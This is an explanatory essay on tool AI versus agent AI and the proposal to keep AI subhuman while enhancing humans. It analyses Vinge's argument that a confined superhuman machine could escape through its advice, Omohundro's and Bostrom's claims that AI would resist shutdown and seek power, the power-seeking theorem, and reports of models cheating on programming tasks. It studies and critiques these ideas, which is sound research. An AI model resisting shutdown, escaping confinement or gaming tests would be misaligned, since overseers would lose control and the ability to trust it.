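# Tool AI and agent AI: can machines be kept as tools while humans enhance themselves?

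## Tools, agents and the proposal to enhance humans instead

A tool AI produces information or plans for a person to use and takes no action in the world itself. An agent AI selects and carries out actions towards a goal, over several steps, without a person approving each step. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in 2012, according to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The idea of a machine that helps people think and leaves the decisions to them is about fifty years older.

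The distinction between tool AI and agent AI is central to an old proposal for a safe future, which is to keep AI below general human level and in the tool role, and to raise human intelligence instead. This rules out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. It also rules out machine superintelligence, but still allows superintelligence through human enhancement. A superintelligence is an AI, or an enhanced mind, far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a similar concept from the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good's definition of an "ultraintelligent machine".

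### One journey at four levels

Suppose a traveller in Leeds has a meeting in Lyon on Thursday. A tool AI in its simplest form lists the possible routes with times and prices, and the traveller compares them, picks one and buys the tickets.

At the next level up, the software recommends a single route. It is still a tool, because only the traveller acts outside the screen, but it now makes much of the judgement. A traveller who always accepts the first suggestion is in practice letting the software decide, even though the decision is formally still theirs.

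At the third level the software fills in the forms, shows the total, and pays only when the traveller presses a button. It falls between tool AI and agent AI, because it acts in the world but needs approval for each step. At the fourth level the software is an agent AI, which acts without being asked. It finds Thursday's meeting in the calendar, buys the tickets, reserves a hotel, rebooks when a strike cancels the train, and sends the traveller a message afterwards.

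Autonomy, the degree to which a system works without human direction or approval, increases from the first level to the fourth. Engineers have graded it for a long time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea machines to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use.

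*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper describes how the same model, with the same software tools, would handle the same request at each level. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research and opens the browser, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. A collaborator edits a plan drafted by the agent, and the two divide the work. A consultant can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may have no means of taking over. The agent contacts an approver only when a risky step needs approval, and an observer can only watch.

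One view is that developers decide how autonomous a system is, separately from how capable it is. The proposal to keep AI as a tool needs something like this to be true, since otherwise every gain in ability would reduce human control. But developers who limit a system's autonomy now could change that decision later.

The third level of the Lyon trip also shows that "approval" can describe very different roles. If the software waits at every step, the traveller is still the operator. If it plans the trip, reserves the hotel and cancels an old ticket on its own, and stops only before it takes payment, the traveller has become an approver, one level from the top of the scale. The button on the screen looks the same in both cases, and users do get confused about their role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood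 when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

The word "tool" also causes confusion because programmers use it for any function that an AI agent can call, such as a web search or a payment service. An AI with many tools in this sense may be very far from a tool AI. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts these functions into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email.

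### What a system may do, and what it aims at

The levels so far differ in what the software is allowed to do. Whether it has goals of its own is a separate question, and people who argue about tool AI often confuse the two.

The route planner is a tool under the definition above because it takes no action. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, instead defines a tool as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as a participant quotes him in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a LessWrong reading-group discussion of the book. Under his definition, the planner is a tool because nobody designed it to pursue a goal.

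An oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, can be a tool under one of the two definitions but not the other. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* describes a superintelligent system with no ability to act in the world, and credits the name to Bostrom. An oracle takes no more action than a route planner does, but it may have goals about its answers, and a tool in the original sense has none.

Two versions of the second-level travel software illustrate the difference. One scores every route by travel time and prints the best. The other scores every message it could print by how likely the traveller is to buy through the company's site after reading it. Neither can access a bank account, and on most days both may print the same sentence. But the second version favours messages that hide a cheaper route whenever hiding it raises sales. No one has to program in the deception, because a search for the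 messages that sell best will find it.

The reading-group post illustrates this distinction with a plan for making paperclips. A system can search for a plan that would yield many paperclips if a person carried it out, or for words that would lead to many paperclips once a person heard them. The first search ranks an effective plan that sounds terrible above a persuasive plan that would yield fewer paperclips, so it doesn't select for persuasiveness. The remaining danger, according to the post, is that the person may overlook some perverse way in which the plan produces paperclips.

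A system can also act without having goals. A standing order that buys the same train ticket every Monday acts without being asked each time, but it has no goal. Lassiter and Bent call such designs reactive architectures. They consist of rules that each tie a condition to an action, with no internal picture of the world. A purely reactive system can cope only with situations its designers considered in advance. Feng and colleagues cite the textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. By that definition, a purely reactive system is still an agent.

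Companies and researchers still define "agent" differently. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a third definition, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which requires goal-directed action across several domains with limited external control. Lassiter and Bent respond to the disagreement by grading systems on five dimensions instead of classifying each as an agent or not. They treat autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions.

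Even "goals of its own" can mean two things. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, in which a system chooses how to pursue goals set by someone else, from strong autonomy, in which it also sets the goals. The fourth-level travel agent needs only weak autonomy, since it can work all week without hearing from the traveller and still serve a purpose that the traveller or the company gave it.

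The distinction matters for safety because the remedies differ. According to Stein, the language model inside an agent determines whether it tends to misbehave, and the tools it can use determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. An agent that has only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot act. Removing an agent's ability to make payments therefore limits what it can do with bad goals, but doesn't change those goals. Much of the fear of advanced AI is about its goals, and rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

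The answers can also differ between parts of one system. Developers usually surround a model with a scaffold, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design in which the scaffold may run searches and database lookups under audited criteria, while the predictor at the centre has to remain honest and free of goals. A safety claim about the predictor does not by itself cover everything the scaffold does with it.

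### Why "subhuman" is hard to apply

The proposal also needs a limit on AI ability. Subhuman AI has less general ability than capable humans, though it may exceed them at particular tasks. General ability is hard to define because machine ability has never risen evenly across tasks.

Machine ability was already uneven in 1960, when the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider surveyed the field in an essay on cooperation between people and computers. One IBM 704 program proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. Several other programs rivalled human performance in restricted areas, but nobody would have called the IBM 704 nearly human. Present systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Felicia and colleagues on spatial tasks, in which an agent trained at centimetre scale, on tasks such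 as surgical suturing, fails at kilometre-scale tasks such as urban planning.

A regulator enforcing the ceiling would have to decide from such a profile whether a system counts as "subhuman", and the obvious rules are either too strict or too loose. Requiring a system to be worse than people at everything would rule out a pocket calculator, while requiring it to be worse only at something that matters would allow a system that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

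That leaves some kind of average, but the same system can score above or below a human expert's 1 depending on how the tasks are weighted. For example, a hypothetical system might perform three times as well as an expert at one task and a fifth as well at another. With equal weights, it scores (3 + 0.2) / 2 = 1.6. With nine-tenths of the weight on the second task, it scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48.

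The scores are unreliable too. Lassiter and Bent report that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark results, that evaluations seldom detect this, and that costs vary with the scaffold. So an inspector who tests a model with a plain scaffold could pass it as subhuman, even though a customer could get more out of it with a better scaffold. An average is also a poor guide to danger, because a system with weak overall scores might still be excellent at a dangerous task such as breaking into computers.

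### Making people more capable

The other half of the proposal is intelligence amplification, which means improving human mental abilities through external tools, interfaces or changes to the brain. Its modern form goes back to two texts from the early 1960s, neither of which proposed changing the brain.

The first is Licklider's essay. In the partnership that Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He had some homemade evidence that this would help. In 1957 he kept track of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs. In one case he spent hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then needed only seconds to see the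 answer. (He was the only subject, and he said himself that he might not be typical.)

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only that a "fairly long interim" would come first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. On that basis he allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. Today's proposal would instead make the interim permanent, or at least very long.

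Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the idea a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated the person as one part of a system that also includes language, physical artefacts, methods of work and training. His example is an architect at a screen with a computer "clerk". She enters the walls and windows of a house, and the clerk computes that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. She still decides what to do about the window, so the clerk fits the description of tool AI, a term that appeared some fifty years later.

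Engelbart adopted the phrase "intelligence amplification", whose root he credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, but said it did not imply any attempt to increase native intelligence. In his view, the larger system that includes the person becomes more intelligent while the person's own intelligence stays the same. He also thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited people's intellectual effectiveness.

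Not all later writers shared that view. In 1993 Vinge counted biological improvement of the human mind, along with computer interfaces, among the possible ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Cognitive enhancement is the part of intelligence amplification that changes the person, through drugs, genes or implants. Implants are a borderline case, because an electrode in the brain alters the body but may only give its owner a faster connection to a computer.

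Improving people's tools and changing people themselves pose different problems for the proposal. A software tool can reach millions of users within months, but it helps them only while they are using it. If the tool is itself an AI, the ceiling on AI capability also limits how much it can help. Changes to the person, such as a sharper memory, avoid this limit because they do not depend on the power of any machine, but they have to work in living brains and meet medical and legal requirements.

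### Three conditions

Put together, the proposal can succeed only if three things hold.

The first, the tool condition, is that AI below general human level stays a tool. It must have neither the power to act nor goals that would distort its answers, even after customers have connected it to scaffolds and payment systems.

The second, the stopping condition, is that developers and states stop there. They need a line they can recognise, which the trouble with "subhuman" puts in doubt, and they need to resist the temptation to cross it. One source of that temptation, according to the reading-group post on tool AI, is that keeping people in every decision is costly if they are slow or scarce compared with AI, so there may be strong pressure to use agents instead.

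The third, the enhancement condition, is that enhanced humans gain enough, soon enough. How much is enough depends on what people hoped to get from AGI, such as cures for diseases or an understanding of minds good enough to build a safe one. How soon the gains must come depends on how long the stop can last. A ban that held for two centuries would leave time for slow biological enhancement, but if it began to fail after ten years, the gains would have to come from methods that already exist.

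The cases relevant to the tool condition are the 2012 dispute over a general AI that works like Google Maps, the move of language models from answering questions to acting, Eric Drexler's proposal for many AI services in place of one agent, and Yoshua Bengio's design for a predictor without goals. Those relevant to the stopping condition are Vinge's argument that a superhuman machine cannot be a tool, Anthony Aguirre's proposal to limit AI to tools by law, and again the history of language models, which shows what companies chose to sell. The remaining cases concern the enhancement condition. They are teams of humans and machines in chess and other fields, brain–computer interfaces, brain emulation, and the biological enhancement of intelligence.

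## Vinge's 1993 argument that a superhuman machine cannot be a tool

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that people would soon create minds greater than their own, and that they could not keep such minds as tools. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if such minds were created before 2005 or after 2030.

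If Vinge was right about tools, the proposal to keep AI as a tool depends on its limit on AI ability, because no machine above that limit would remain a tool. Vinge also thought that nobody could enforce such a limit, which directly challenges the proposal's stopping condition.

### From Good's machine to the rabbits

Vinge started from I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which Good (1966) defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

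Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that people could no more have Good's machine as a tool than a rabbit, a robin or a chimpanzee can have a person as one. Vinge made the comparison in one sentence and gave no separate argument for it.

Vinge's remark is a little unfair to Good. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already named the extermination of the human race and utopia as the two possible outcomes. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing saying in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Good's remedy was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge's rabbit comparison leaves out this possibility, because rabbits did not choose what humans want.

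### Confinement and rules

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in the 1980s that people could confine a superhuman device, physically or with rules, and then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge replied that neither kind of confinement would work.

To argue that physical confinement would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A master who spends one minute on a reply gives the prisoner almost two years to think. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of its own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years inside.

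The arithmetic is right, but speed alone doesn't show that the prisoner could escape. Vinge called speed alone "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at a single human insight. The value of extra time therefore depends on what the mind can do with it. The prisoner is also short of information. If the masters answer one message a day, it waits 2,700 years of its own time for each reply, and it can't test a plan against them any faster than they respond.

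Confinement is still a weak protection because the masters keep the machine for its advice. Each time they follow that advice, the machine influences what happens in the world. They could avoid this by never reading its output, but then they would have no reason to run it.

The thought experiment has a larger gap. Vinge's readers assume, without noticing, that the machine wants to get out, as a person locked in a house would. A machine with no preference between inside and outside could think for 2,700 years without planning an escape.

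Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than versions without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous versions. Whether this happens depends on the rule. A rule against inventing figures makes an accounting program more valuable, and no rival gains by dropping it. But if a company's design software must wait while an engineer spends an hour reviewing each of its 200 daily decisions, the company needs 200 hours of engineers' time every day. If a competitor's software goes ahead without approval, the company's managers will soon ask whether all those reviews are necessary. Human approval keeps a system in the tool role, but it also slows the system down.

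Vinge made a similar argument about laws. He wrote that even if every government understood the threat and was deadly afraid of it, progress would continue, because each advance brings such a large economic, military and even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. He cited no history of failed bans, and governments that were all truly afraid might watch each other closely, but his point is that each would still gain by cheating. This is a claim about people, so it would hold even if the machines had no goals.

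### Intelligence amplification as the easier road

Vinge thought people could neither prevent nor confine superhuman intelligence, so he looked for a better way to reach it. He recommended intelligence amplification, mostly through networks and human-computer interfaces.

He thought it very likely that this was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Someone who builds on a human mind can use abilities that nobody understands, whereas an AI researcher has to find out what those abilities are and build them from nothing. Vinge added that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. He also cited Lynn Margulis's argument that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution.

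His list of projects included software for group work, joint human–computer art, mixed teams at chess tournaments, and direct links to the brain. It also included decision-support systems, which bear closely on tool AI. Vinge found the systems of his day too "oracular", meaning that they informed users but let users guide them too little, and he wanted guidance to go both ways.

Vinge's views only partly match those of present-day supporters of enhancement. He said he did not want less AI research, and he did not want to stop short of superintelligence. He saw enhancement as another path to it, one in which humans might become their own successors.

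He had hoped to show that this path was clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. Amplifying individuals could create what one of his informal reviewers called a rather sinister elite. Humans also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, while a machine built from scratch might be much more benign. This complicates the rabbit comparison, because a new mind need not have the motives of an evolved one.

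In a later conference talk, Vinge (2005) gave a more definite reason to prefer amplification. He distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. He said that enhanced researchers might be able to keep up with events as the runaway approached, which might not slow anything down but could allow some thought and control.

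In the same talk, Vinge repeated an objection from his friend Mike Gannis and accepted it as valid: people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", and designed machines could be much less destructive. Vinge suggested reducing the danger by encouraging public research, because nobody can ban secret military work, and by letting as many people as possible benefit. Both measures make it less likely that one small group gets far ahead of everyone else, but neither makes people themselves less destructive.

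### The missing premise

In the rabbit comparison, intelligence determines who is whose tool. But humans also have purposes of their own because evolution gave them hunger, fear and ambition, whereas engineers build and train the machine. So the comparison works only if high intelligence gives a machine goals of its own, or at least makes such goals very likely.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning, can go together with more or less any final goal. People usually cite the thesis as a warning that a clever machine need not be kind, but it is equally a reason not to assume that such a machine shares the human wish to be free. Bostrom also warned against reading human motives into machines. He borrowed an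 example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who pointed to old science-fiction magazines that showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The pictures assumed that an alien would be attracted to the same things as a human. Vinge comes close to the same mistake when he likens a confined machine to a human prisoner who wants to escape.

Other writers have tried to supply the premise without relying on human psychology. Among the first was the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that systems with very different designs would protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

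In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources in order to play chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) condenses his argument about shutdown. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is off, so it should try to stay on.

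The conclusion follows quickly because Omohundro's definition assumes so much. At the start of the talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. This definition describes an agent AI, so the argument does not cover a machine that is intelligent in some other way.

It does not cover ordinary chess programs either. The 2018 blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, from Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the program's search space. Such a program compares positions of pieces on 64 squares. No position contains a power switch, and no legal move prevents anyone from reaching it, so the program doesn't rate shutdown as a bad outcome. Its goal applies only within the task of chess and doesn't include making sure that any chess gets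 played.

This reply works well for chess programs and for the route planner in the Lyon example. It works less well for a system that has a general model of the world, including its own computer, and plans over all of it. Such a system can include "someone turns me off" among the outcomes it compares. How well the reply works therefore depends on which outcomes a system evaluates and which actions it can choose from, and engineers have some control over both.

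### Useful for the goal, or likely to happen?

Bostrom gave Omohundro's idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals because those subgoals help with a wide range of final goals. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, file a tax return to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it.

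Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. An agent that only wants to answer the present question has little reason to care what happens afterward. Even a long-term goal may not require any particular copy of the agent to survive, since software can copy itself. It would matter more to such an agent that some future system still has the same goal. Bostrom therefore considered goal preservation in a sense more fundamental than survival, though he listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

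In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out a gap in the thesis. Even if certain things would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent is likely to pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

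A defender can fairly answer that Thorstad's scruples are themselves goals, and that nobody knows how to give them to a machine reliably. But that is a different argument, in which the danger comes from failures in training, and someone has to show that those failures will be severe. A harmless machine that values green tea slightly too much is also misaligned, as Thorstad points out.

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, put the thesis into a formal model of decision-making in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He concludes that the thesis contains at least an element of truth but may have limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Humans have roughly that kind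 of power over rabbits. His result therefore gives some support to Vinge's claim about superhuman agents, but much less to the same claim about weak systems with few ways to act.

### Money pumps and coherence

A more ambitious argument is that goals follow from competence itself. On this view, an agent with inconsistent preferences loses resources for nothing, so a capable agent would remove the inconsistencies. It would end up acting as if it maximised a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is.

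Omohundro used three American cities to explain the loss. Suppose an agent prefers New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis. It has a ticket to Chicago and $100, and will pay $1 for any swap it considers an improvement. A dealer offers New York for Chicago, then Memphis for New York, then Chicago for Memphis, and the agent accepts each time. After three swaps it has its original ticket and $97. The dealer can repeat this cycle, called a money pump, until the agent has made 100 swaps and has a ticket to New York and no money.

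No utility function fits such preferences. Memphis would need a higher utility than New York, New York a higher utility than Chicago, and Chicago a higher utility than Memphis, which is impossible. Omohundro argued that markets and natural selection penalise irrationalities of this kind once a competitor exploits them. A self-improving AI would also remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. It would then approach the rational agent of economic theory, which maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

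Rohin Shah, a computer scientist who later worked on the power-seeking theorem, objected that any behaviour fits some utility function if utility is assigned to whole histories instead of to outcomes such as being in Memphis. Suppose a robot only twitches. If the history with exactly those twitches has a utility of 1 and every other history has 0, the robot maximises utility perfectly. The same method works for a route planner that prints a list of trains and then stops. It even works for the traveller with the three cities, if the traveller values the sequence of swaps.

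So the statement that a capable system acts as if it maximised a utility function is consistent with any behaviour, and it doesn't imply that the system will resist shutdown. That prediction requires the further assumption that the system's utility depends on how the world turns out in the long run, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step, the claim that there are theorems showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue a course that is worse by its own standards. The theorems people cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, start from axioms about preferences and derive a utility function from them. They don't cover what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom. That requires money-pump arguments, which rest on further assumptions.

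His main example is completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent has no preference between a ticket to Rome and a ticket to Paris, and still has none when $5 is added to the Paris ticket. It starts with the Paris ticket and $5, and swaps both for the Rome ticket. It then swaps the Rome ticket for the Paris ticket alone, so it has lost $5 through two swaps it didn't object to.

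But the agent can avoid this without completing its preferences. It only has to refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It gave up Paris plus $5, so it refuses plain Paris and keeps Rome. Nobody can pump it this way, even though it still has no single scale for scoring Rome and Paris. This matters for safety because a capable agent could then have no preference between some outcomes, perhaps including whether it runs for a longer or shorter time.

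The money pump shows that circular preferences over outcomes make a trading system lose money. It does not show that a system must have preferences about outcomes in the world at all, which Vinge's comparison depends on.

### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and three colleagues instead ask which actions would be best for most goals. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a reward to each state. A policy specifies which action to take in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They prove that in many such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

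Their measure of power is the average success an agent could have across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for being there. V* is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the reward functions one considers possible. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

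Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has more power, because it gets the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average.

Here "most" means most of the ways a set of rewards can be assigned to outcomes. For example, suppose an agent in a hallway can enter a left-hand room with one place to stay, enter a right-hand room with two, or shut down for good. (In the original example, the left-hand room also has a spot where the agent can't remain without leaving and coming back.) The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four resting places, counting shutdown, in 24 ways, and shutdown receives the 4 in six of them. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward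 therefore avoids shutdown in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues had proved "at least half" for this environment. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the bound to at least three-quarters. It also noted that in the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but ignoring the usual score, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour immediate death. As in the hallway, the reason is that being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach.

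Keeping options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues' result also suggests that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would reduce what the robot can do later. Their paper includes an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

The authors acknowledge that the theorem has conditions. It concerns optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. It covers finite environments in which the agent can see the full state. These environments also need certain symmetries, in which one set of options contains a copy of another with the labels changed. The authors only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

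They also concede that developers do not choose reward functions at random. The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, including those no engineer would write down. This is Thorstad's main complaint. An agent maximises the rewards it has, so we can learn little about what it will do by counting the rearrangements that would make it behave otherwise.

In another example, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If there are 97 states in Dreamland and three resting places in the two rooms, randomly assigning 100 different rewards to these states puts the highest one in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents should then choose to enter Dreamland. Unless this really does solve the shutdown problem, counting states is a poor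 way to predict behaviour.

The second conclusion seems right. A sensible agent would treat the 97 kinds of sheep-counting as about equally worthless, so having more of them to choose from wouldn't matter to it. But the same objection weakens any confident forecast that the agent will avoid shutdown, because that forecast also came from counting states.

Thorstad cites a further difficulty from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. Gallow argues that disempowering humans could remove options, because it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. The theorem still counts against the view that only human psychology could make a machine resist shutdown, because Turner and colleagues derive the tendency from the structure of the environment, without assuming a survival instinct. But they assume a system that already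 chooses its actions to maximise long-run reward, so the theorem can't show that an intelligent tool would become such a system.

### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that being able to do long tasks and appearing to want things are more or less the same fact. Writing a long series of novels or carrying out a large engineering project involves surprises that no plan covers. To finish, a system must keep returning to the same target, whatever gets in its way, instead of drifting to a new aim at each surprise. Soares calls this wanting in a behaviourist sense, and makes no claim about what happens inside the machine.

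He also claims, with less argument, that an AI's goal need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want good food, warmth and admiration, and they invented contraception once they had the means. An AI could likewise do well in training because it pursues a mixture of goals that happened to go with success. Developers who later try to shut it down become another obstacle to those goals.

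The travel agent from Leeds shows how much the two claims differ. To get its customer to Lyon on Thursday, the software has to notice the strike, find a coach and rebook the hotel. It keeps returning to the target, so it "wants" the customer in Lyon in Soares's sense. If the customer then cancels the trip, software whose target is "this person is in Lyon on Thursday" will treat the cancellation as an obstacle, like the strike. If its target is "carry out this person's current instructions", the cancellation changes what counts as success, and the software will pursue a refund just as persistently. Long tasks require a target that stays stable while the task lasts, but it can be one that the user is able to change.

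Critics of Soares also ask which part of an AI system does the wanting. A calculator is still only a calculator when it is part of a machine that pursues profit. Similarly, a scaffold may prompt a language model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and start again. The persistence then comes from the loop, and the goal from the user's request. One critic predicted that AI would learn to write novels with proper foreshadowing while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Others replied that nobody knows how to measure "tool-like" well enough to settle such a bet.

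This reply supports a claim about the model but not one about the product. If the software empties someone's account, that person is unlikely to care whether the goal was in the model, the loop or the prompt. The difference matters to engineers because they can rewrite a prompt in a minute but may not know how to change a goal that training has put into the model.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training does give machines goals. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and can't make them docile just by wanting to. They say that AIs tend to become more driven and behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Among other evidence, they cite models that cheated on programming tasks although neither users nor developers wanted them to. They add that companies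 are trying to build agents because customers and investors want them.

The cheating shows that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, which is a problem for anyone who wants a reliable tool. It is weaker evidence of lasting goals. A model that rigs a test to pass is pursuing success at its current task, perhaps too literally, and may have no aim once the task is over. To show that the goal belongs to the system, researchers would need to see the same aim persist across unrelated tasks, or see the model protect it from attempts to change it.

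Thorstad is more optimistic about training. The best-known examples of systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as training covers more situations. He also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But what a system says it would do is poor evidence of what it does when it can act, and how models have behaved when able to act is a better test.

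### The version that survives

None of these arguments shows that intelligence alone brings goals, so Vinge's original claim, that a machine far more intelligent than people would not be their tool because of that intelligence, is unproven. A superhuman predictor with no goals for what people do with its predictions remains conceivable, and Yoshua Bengio's design is an attempt to build one.

Vinge's argument is much harder to dismiss if it is limited to systems that choose actions by their long-run effects on the world and whose goals do not give way when people try to correct them. Such a system has a reason to prevent shutdown and gain resources, and greater intelligence makes it more likely to notice that reason and succeed in acting on it. For a superhuman agent of this kind, the rabbit comparison is fair, and so is the locked house comparison, because the agent has a reason to escape.

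Whether anyone builds such a system depends largely on what people want from AI, and Vinge's point about competition applies here without any theory of machine goals. Customers will often pay more for a finished project than for advice on how to do it. If Soares is right that long projects need a system that keeps returning to its target, those customers are paying developers to make AI more goal-directed, even if they would all have been content with a tool.

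## The 2012 dispute over a general AI that works like Google Maps

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers expected a general AI to be an agent and were studying how to give it goals that would be safe for people. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work like Google Maps instead, and he objected that the researchers had assumed it would be an agent without arguing for it. He made the same objection to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, whose definition of AI already includes goals.

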